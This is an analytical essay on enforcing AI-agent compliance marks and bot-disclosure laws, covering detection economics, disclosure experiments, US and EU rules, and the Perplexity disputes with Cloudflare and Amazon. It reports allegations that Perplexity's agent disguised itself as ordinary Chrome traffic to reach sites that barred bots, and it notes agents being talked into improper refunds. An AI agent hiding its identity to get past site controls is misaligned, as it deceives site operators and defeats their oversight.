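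The withdrawal figures give a similarly wide range. Suppose 5 percent of certified organic operations, or about 2,400, cheat. If only the 14 revocations in fiscal 2019 were for cheating, the program caught 0.6 percent of the cheats that year. If all the suspensions were also for cheating, it caught 26 percent. For deliberate fraud, a 1 to 15 percent chance of being caught each year seems a reasonable guess, but the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

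Constant's forfeiture equaled 90 percent of his total sales, which suggests it was meant to cover all his revenue from falsely labeled grain. If the organic premium made up half the price, the false label earned him about $64 million, and he forfeited $128 million. On these figures, a seven-year fraud loses money on average only if the chance of being caught is more than half. That corresponds to a yearly chance of about 9 percent, which is within the estimated range, so it isn't clear whether even this penalty was large enough to deter him.

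The true financial loss was probably smaller, because Constant had paid other farmers for much of the grain and may not have had $128 million left. But the calculation leaves out prison, which many people would pay a great deal to avoid.

In the earlier example, the expected penalty for an AI mark worth $1 million a year had to reach $930,000. If the chance of detection were 15 percent, anyone caught using the mark falsely would have to lose $6.2 million. If it were 1 percent, they would have to lose $93 million. Few startups could pay that much, so improving detection matters more for an AI agent mark than raising fines.

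### Catching more false bearers among AI agents

An AI agent's activity can be recorded much more fully than a cornfield's, because software can log every conversation and payment. The company could send the certifier a digital fingerprint of each day's log, so that later changes would be detectable. The company could still leave events out of the log, so an inspector should also compare the refunds in it with the payment processor's own records, much as an organic inspector compares sales with land. Companies would also have to keep logs for years, because the EU AI Act's six-month minimum would cover only a small part of a fraud as long as Constant's.

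Complaints mainly expose violations that people can see. At the end of 2023, 69 percent of the organic program's open cases were about uncertified sellers making organic claims, and only 12 percent were about fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service. Customers may report a fake AI badge or an abusive answer, but a customer who receives an improper refund has no reason to complain.

The company will often be the first to learn of a failure. A certifier can require it to report incidents, but a company that expects to lose its mark for every report will hide failures. The heaviest penalties should therefore be for concealment, which is also easier to prove than cheating on a test, since one internal message may be enough. Product-safety law has a precedent. EconoTimes reports that in June 2025, two former executives of the appliance company Gree USA received prison sentences of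 38 and 40 months for conspiring to defraud the Consumer Product Safety Commission and failing to report a hazard.

Large frauds also need helpers, any of whom might talk. Five other men pleaded guilty in the Constant case. If each of five people has a 5 percent chance of reporting a fraud in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. Constant's suppliers had little reason to report him because they were profiting too, but a salaried engineer who knows that a company faked its test results may gain nothing from the fraud. A reward could make reporting more attractive. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and a certifier could pay informers a share of the penalties it collects. It should pay only after confirming an accusation, because rewards also attract false ones.

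Outsiders can also test agents. UL (2018) told a Senate committee that test purchases from suspicious online sellers had led to raids on two California warehouses, where officials seized an estimated $660,000 of goods. Testing an agent could be much cheaper, but asking for an undeserved refund may break a store's terms or even the law. The certifier could require anyone using the mark to accept tests from registered outsiders, who would return any money they received.

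If such a test costs $1,000 and exposes 80 percent of false bearers, testing a random tenth of all bearers each year would give an 8 percent chance of detecting a false bearer. Reaching the 46.5 percent chance required in the earlier example, where a false bearer could lose $2 million, would mean testing 58 percent of bearers a year. That would cost about $580 per bearer, compared with $17,400 if every test were a full $30,000 inspection.

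Several weak detection methods can add up. If log checks catch 10 percent of false bearers in a year, informers 20 percent and outside tests 30 percent, together they catch about half, provided the methods work independently. They may not, because a company that carefully hides its cheating from testers will probably also hide it from its own staff and keep it out of the logs.

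## Laws that require a bot to say it is a bot

Sellers falsely label grain as organic because the label raises the price. The operator of an AI agent has no need to fake a label that identifies it as software, because the label is true of every bot that shows it. The temptation is to leave the label off, since showing it can lose the operator sales or get the bot blocked from a website.

Suppose a company loses K in yearly profit by disclosing that its agent is a bot. As before, p is the chance that someone catches a company breaking the rule, and L is what the company then loses. It discloses if

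K < pL

A one-line notice takes almost no effort to write and doesn't require paying a certifier. Whether such a law works depends almost entirely on how large K is and whether anyone can detect a bot that doesn't disclose that it is one.

### What disclosure costs a company

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) measured how disclosure affects sales in a field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans*. A financial company in Asia called more than 6,200 customers to sell them loans. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to a proficient salesperson, an inexperienced one or a voice chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot revealed that it was a bot. When it did not reveal this, it sold as much as the proficient salespeople and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it did so at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to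 a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Suppose a company would earn $1 million a year from a chatbot that doesn't disclose it is a bot, and $200,000 from one that does. Not disclosing earns it an extra $800,000. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $8 million to deter the company. At $2,500 per violation, the maximum in some American states, a prosecutor would have to prove more than 3,200 violations to reach that amount.

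Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar drawback to disclosure outside sales, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Nearly 700 people repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they keep cooperating. The researchers paired each participant with a person or a bot, and either told them the truth about their partner or lied. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Participants didn't lose this bias with experience, even though the bots kept cooperating.

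Later studies suggest that distrust is only part of the explanation. In nine experiments by Karpus and colleagues (2021), people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but were more willing to exploit it. A purchasing agent that identifies itself as AI might therefore get a worse deal even from a seller who trusts it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies, but labeling the replies as AI reduced the effect.

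The label doesn't always hurt. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Mozafari and colleagues (2022) found that disclosure made customers more likely to stay with a company when its chatbot failed to solve their problem, perhaps because they expected less of a chatbot.

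K therefore varies widely. The 80 percent drop comes from one company, one product and a chatbot much weaker than today's, so it should not be applied to every agent. But K seems high in sales and emotional support, where people may also care most about whether they are talking to a person.

### Why silence pays more as labels spread

If many bots identify themselves, people start to assume that an unlabeled account belongs to a human. Let b be the share of accounts that are bots and d the share of bots that disclose it. If no human carries the label,

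chance that an unlabeled account is human = (1 − b) / (1 − bd)

The table is based on two assumptions: half of all accounts are bots, and customers' willingness to buy rises in proportion to the chance that they are dealing with a human, up to the full $800,000 from the earlier example.

| Bots that disclose | Chance that an unlabeled account is human | What silence is worth to a bot's operator |
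|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $400,000 |
| 50% | 67% | $533,000 |
| 90% | 91% | $727,000 |
| 99% | 99% | $792,000 |

Bot disclosure laws need stronger enforcement as compliance improves. When more bots disclose, readers are more likely to assume that an account with no disclosure is human, so the remaining dishonest bots gain more by staying silent. With compliance marks, the incentive to cheat falls somewhat as fraud spreads, because readers trust the mark less.

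In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found this kind of effect with warnings on false news headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, readers considered the others more accurate than they did when no headline had one. Nobody seems to have tested this with bots in a real market, where people may also become more suspicious in general as they meet more bots.

### The laws compared

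Legislators have disagreed about which bots need a label. The table compares six American laws with the EU rule.

| Law and starting date | When the company must give notice | Form of notice | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, July 2019 | It uses an online bot to deceive someone in order to sell something or influence a vote | Clear and conspicuous | No enforcer named; the attorney general can use general consumer law | Up to $2,500 per violation under that law |
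| Utah, May 2024, narrowed in 2025 | A consumer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | An answer when asked; professionals must tell clients at the start | State consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine, September 2025 | A chatbot in commerce could make a reasonable consumer think it is human | Clear and conspicuous | Attorney general | Remedies under the unfair trade practices law |
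| New York, November 2025 | Someone uses an AI companion | At the start and every three hours | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243, January 2026 | A companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person, or the user is a known minor | Clear and conspicuous; minors also get a reminder every three hours | Injured users, who can sue | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |
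| Washington's HB 2225, January 2027 | Someone uses a companion chatbot | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Attorney general and private lawsuits | Remedies under the consumer protection law |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), August 2026 | An AI system interacts directly with a person, unless this is obvious | Clear, and no later than the first interaction | Mainly national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

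A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law and SB 243 exempt customer-service bots, so neither would apply to a store's refund agent. Maine's law would apply if the agent seemed human, and Utah's would apply if a customer asked whether it was a bot. California's 2019 law applies only if there is intent to deceive, which is hard to prove. It also covers only online accounts, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that makes ordinary phone calls, like the one in the sales experiment.

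At least five states have a disclosure law. The total depends on whether one also counts narrower rules, such as Utah's separate law on mental-health chatbots. Washington's requirements haven't taken effect yet.

Federal law could override these rules, but attempts in 2025 didn't. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a national law that would replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law on its own. The order also exempts child-safety laws from the proposed replacement, which could protect parts of the companion laws.

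### What Article 50 requires of a chatbot

Article 50(1) is the broadest rule in the table because it applies even if the company doesn't intend to deceive and the customer doesn't ask. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) let a company skip the notice as obvious only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify for this exception, but a help-desk chatbot doesn't.

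Under the guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a marking that only software can read. Calling the bot an "assistant" is also too ambiguous. One prominent notice before the first interaction usually suffices, but riskier uses, such as financial advice or AI companions, are likely to need reminders. The bot must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in a call reduced the loss of sales, but Article 50 doesn't allow that delay.

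An agent that books, negotiates or buys things must also disclose whom it is acting for, according to the guidelines. This would help a person negotiating with it, but Article 50(1) itself mentions only disclosing that the system is AI. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice might not accept the extra duty.

The rule may have a loophole for teams of people and AI. A company doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote a reply if an employee properly reviewed and sent it. It isn't enough that an employee could have stepped in, but a company could still pay one employee to approve hundreds of replies an hour. An inspector would need the company's records to tell whether anyone had read the replies.

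Article 50(1) also puts the duty on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. But a store that rents the agent, rather than the provider, may be the one that profits when customers aren't told it is a bot. The provider therefore has to design the notice so that it still appears when someone else runs the agent.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show that they mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes, as parts of Article 50 require. The code doesn't cover the notice that tells people they are talking to an AI. Companies that don't sign the code may get more requests for information. Providers of older systems had until December 2, 2026, to start marking content, but they got no extra time to add the notice.

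### An agent's clicks, posts and payments

An agent can influence people without talking to them, for example by liking a thousand political posts. In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a brief for the research organization GovAI, Chan (2025) argued that Article 50(2) of the law probably requires companies to label such actions too. That provision requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the systems' "outputs" in a form that software can read.

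Chan gives three reasons to count actions as outputs:

- The act's definition of an AI system lists "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among its examples of outputs, and a purchase or a post fits that description.
- The phrase "such as" before the examples shows that the list is incomplete. The definition also describes a system as inferring from its input how to generate outputs, which is how an agent arrives at a purchase.
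- Agents often produce their actions as text, and the article covers synthetic text.

Chan argues that labels on actions would also serve the law's purpose, because people can mistake an agent's likes and shares for human opinion. These labels are technically easy to add because a request to a website is structured text. A provider could include a line such as "AI_generated: True" and sign it digitally to show who added it.

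The argument covers too much. Chan acknowledges that on this reading even the probabilities a model calculates for its next word count as outputs, although hardly any user sees them. He therefore limits the duty to cases where marking is useful and feasible.

The Commission's guidelines instead exempt actions that people aren't meant to perceive directly, such as web requests and browser actions. An agent's comment needs a mark because people read it, but a payment or a click doesn't. Likes are harder to classify because each one is a browser action, but people see the total. The exemption seems to cover likes, so Chan's best example wouldn't need a mark.

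Even if the courts side with Chan, anyone who controls the request can delete the label, and the action still works. Chan answers that recipients could refuse unlabeled requests, but that works only if they can tell which unlabeled requests come from agents, or if they demand credentials from everyone.

### The enforcement record

California's bot law has been in force for more than seven years, and the state's attorney general has apparently never brought a public case under it. This is more likely due to the law's design than to companies complying. The law doesn't specify who enforces it, and a prosecutor has to prove both that the company meant to mislead people about the bot and that it did so to deceive them about the content. The newer laws are easier to apply but have had little time to produce cases, and Article 50 has applied for only four months.

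The clearest American cases about hidden bots rest on general consumer law. In 2016, the dating site Ashley Madison settled charges by the FTC and several states that it had used fake profiles of women to persuade men to pay. It paid $1.6 million in the settlement, which also covered a data breach. Company files that hackers leaked in 2015 indicated that software was sending messages from many of the profiles.

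In 2019, the FTC settled with the owner of Devumi, a company that sold fake followers, views and likes. The settlement imposed a $2.5 million judgment but suspended most of it once he paid $250,000. Since October 2024, a federal rule has banned buying or selling fake social media influence, including followers generated by bots, to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. This covers some of the synthetic likes that Chan worries about. The rule doesn't cover an activist who runs such bots to promote a political cause.

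### Why text doesn't give a bot away

The Ashley Madison files mattered because nobody could prove from the messages alone who had written them, and models have since become far better at sounding human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and then pick the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the person 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

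Software detectors mistake some human writing for AI writing, and these errors matter more when most accounts are human. In 2023, OpenAI released a detector that flagged 26 percent of AI-written texts and 9 percent of human-written ones. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 accounts were bots, it would flag 52 bots and 72 people. OpenAI withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. That year, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers. An enforcer who relied on such tools could wrongly accuse call-center workers of being bots.

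Detectors have improved considerably since then, especially on long texts. But a customer-service reply may be only ten words long, and a person may have edited or pasted it. Chan notes that watermarks, which hide a pattern in the choice of words, are also less reliable in short texts.

Company records are better evidence. Suppose a store answers 10,000 chats a day and employs five people to do so, each of whom can handle about 40. Together they can answer about 200, so software must be answering the rest. An inspector could also pose as a customer and ask the agent whether it is human, which would make a false answer easy to document.

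These methods work for a store with a name and an address. An anonymous account on a social network has no payroll to inspect, and its operator may live in another country. The platform may be able to tell that the account is a bot from its login times or its coordination with thousands of other accounts, but the person reading its messages can't.

Another option is to label humans instead. People would gain from showing proof that they are human, so readers would have reason to suspect accounts without it. This restores the usual incentives to carry a mark and to fake it. Someone could rent out their proof to a bot, and people who want to stay anonymous would also come under suspicion.

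### Perplexity and Cloudflare

Websites have a similar problem with agents that visit them. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising some of its web traffic. Cloudflare set up new websites with instructions barring all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and got detailed answers. It reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, other requests arrived from changing internet addresses and looked like ordinary Chrome traffic from a Mac. It estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same kind of test, ChatGPT stopped when a site's instructions barred it.

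Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that company, which rents out automated browsers. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page because a user asked for it differs from a bot that collects pages in bulk. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the issue. Its test websites are fairly strong evidence that Perplexity reached pages off-limits to bots, but the estimate of millions of requests depends on whose traffic it was.

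### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. According to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the core of the dispute is that Perplexity chose not to send a string showing that a user had activated the assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the assistant (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

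Amazon had told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that its agents weren't welcome. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, Mondaq reports. It also argued that the assistant created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery for customers. Amazon said that because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant its instructions, Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers without permission, violating federal and California anti-hacking laws.

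Perplexity replied that its servers never connected to Amazon's. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's computer, sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity and gets instructions back. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

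Both companies have a point. A store has legitimate reasons to know whether software is operating a customer's account, but Amazon also sells its own AI agents and earns money by showing ads to human shoppers. Perplexity would have lost access to the whole store if it had identified its agent, so K was about as high as it could be.

In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, after indicating that the decision was close. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4. It held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. On September 10, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

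The judges decided only what counts as access under the two hacking laws, on the facts before them, so the ruling didn't establish a right to stay silent. They noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

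That weekend, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and says Muse can't see people's passwords.

Article 50 wouldn't settle this kind of dispute in Europe. Its disclosure rule covers interactions with people, so it doesn't apply to a store's website, and the Commission's guidelines exempt web requests from marking. Signed agent traffic doesn't settle it either, since an agent can choose not to sign. Zhang and Xu's proposal to require platforms to admit certified agents would create a better incentive, because an agent would gain access by identifying itself.

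### Silly rules and important ones

When a store's agent tells a shopper that it is software, she might hope that it also obeys rules she can't check, such as a ban on misusing her data. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, studied how obedience to trivial rules relates to obedience to important ones. They call a rule "silly" if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Among the Awá people of Brazil, for example, men use only dark feathers on their arrows. The one man who uses bright feathers, on unusually long arrows, is mocked, although bright feathers presumably work just as well.

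In the model, two members of a group meet, one a potential victim and the other a bystander, and an outsider has a chance to break a rule. Some bystanders punish every violation and others punish none. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains when the outsider obeys and loses when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the outsider's choice doesn't affect the victim.

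Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, so they learn from each meeting. A member whose past experience and starting assumptions amount to α punishers and β non-punishers expects the next bystander to punish with probability

α / (α + β)

If she starts with α = β = 1, an estimate of 50 percent, and then sees eight punishers in nine meetings about silly rules, her estimate rises to 9/11, or 82 percent, before she has risked anything on an important rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if punishers can show what they are without any loss, members' uncertainty about enforcement barely lowers their payoffs once nearly all the rules are silly.

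Another simulation used groups of 100 members in which punishers gave up a little at every meeting to show that they would punish. If they had to give up too much, groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed. If the loss was small enough, these groups survived a false alarm about weak enforcement better than other groups did, and they broke up faster when enforcement really had become too weak to make membership worthwhile.

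In this model, an outsider who obeys a silly rule in front of a punisher will break the next rule in front of someone who doesn't punish, so obedience provides information about the bystanders rather than the outsider. A bot label likewise suggests that somebody is enforcing the disclosure law, but it is much weaker evidence of the character of the company behind the bot.

A shopper who sees labels everywhere could infer that the state enforces the labeling rule, but it may not enforce other rules as well. In the model, punishers see and punish every violation. An attorney general's staff can check a chatbot's opening message from their desks, but they can't see what it does with customers' data.

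People benefit from knowing what they are talking to, so bot disclosure also isn't a silly rule in the strict sense. The notice is easy to write but can lose a company most of its sales, which makes disclosure more informative when it is voluntary. Suppose half of all companies are conscientious. The percentages below are invented.

| Enforcement | Conscientious companies that disclose | Other companies that disclose | Chance that a disclosing company is conscientious |
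|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Strong | 99% | 95% | 51% |

Strong enforcement protects far more customers, but it makes the label almost useless for judging whether a company is conscientious. A missing label is still a bad sign, since only 11 percent of companies without one are conscientious under weak enforcement and 17 percent under strong enforcement.

If a company discloses that its agent is a bot even though it loses sales by doing so, that is some evidence that the company doesn't intend to cheat. It isn't evidence that the agent works, because even a conscientious company may have an agent that a persuasive customer can talk into an improper refund.
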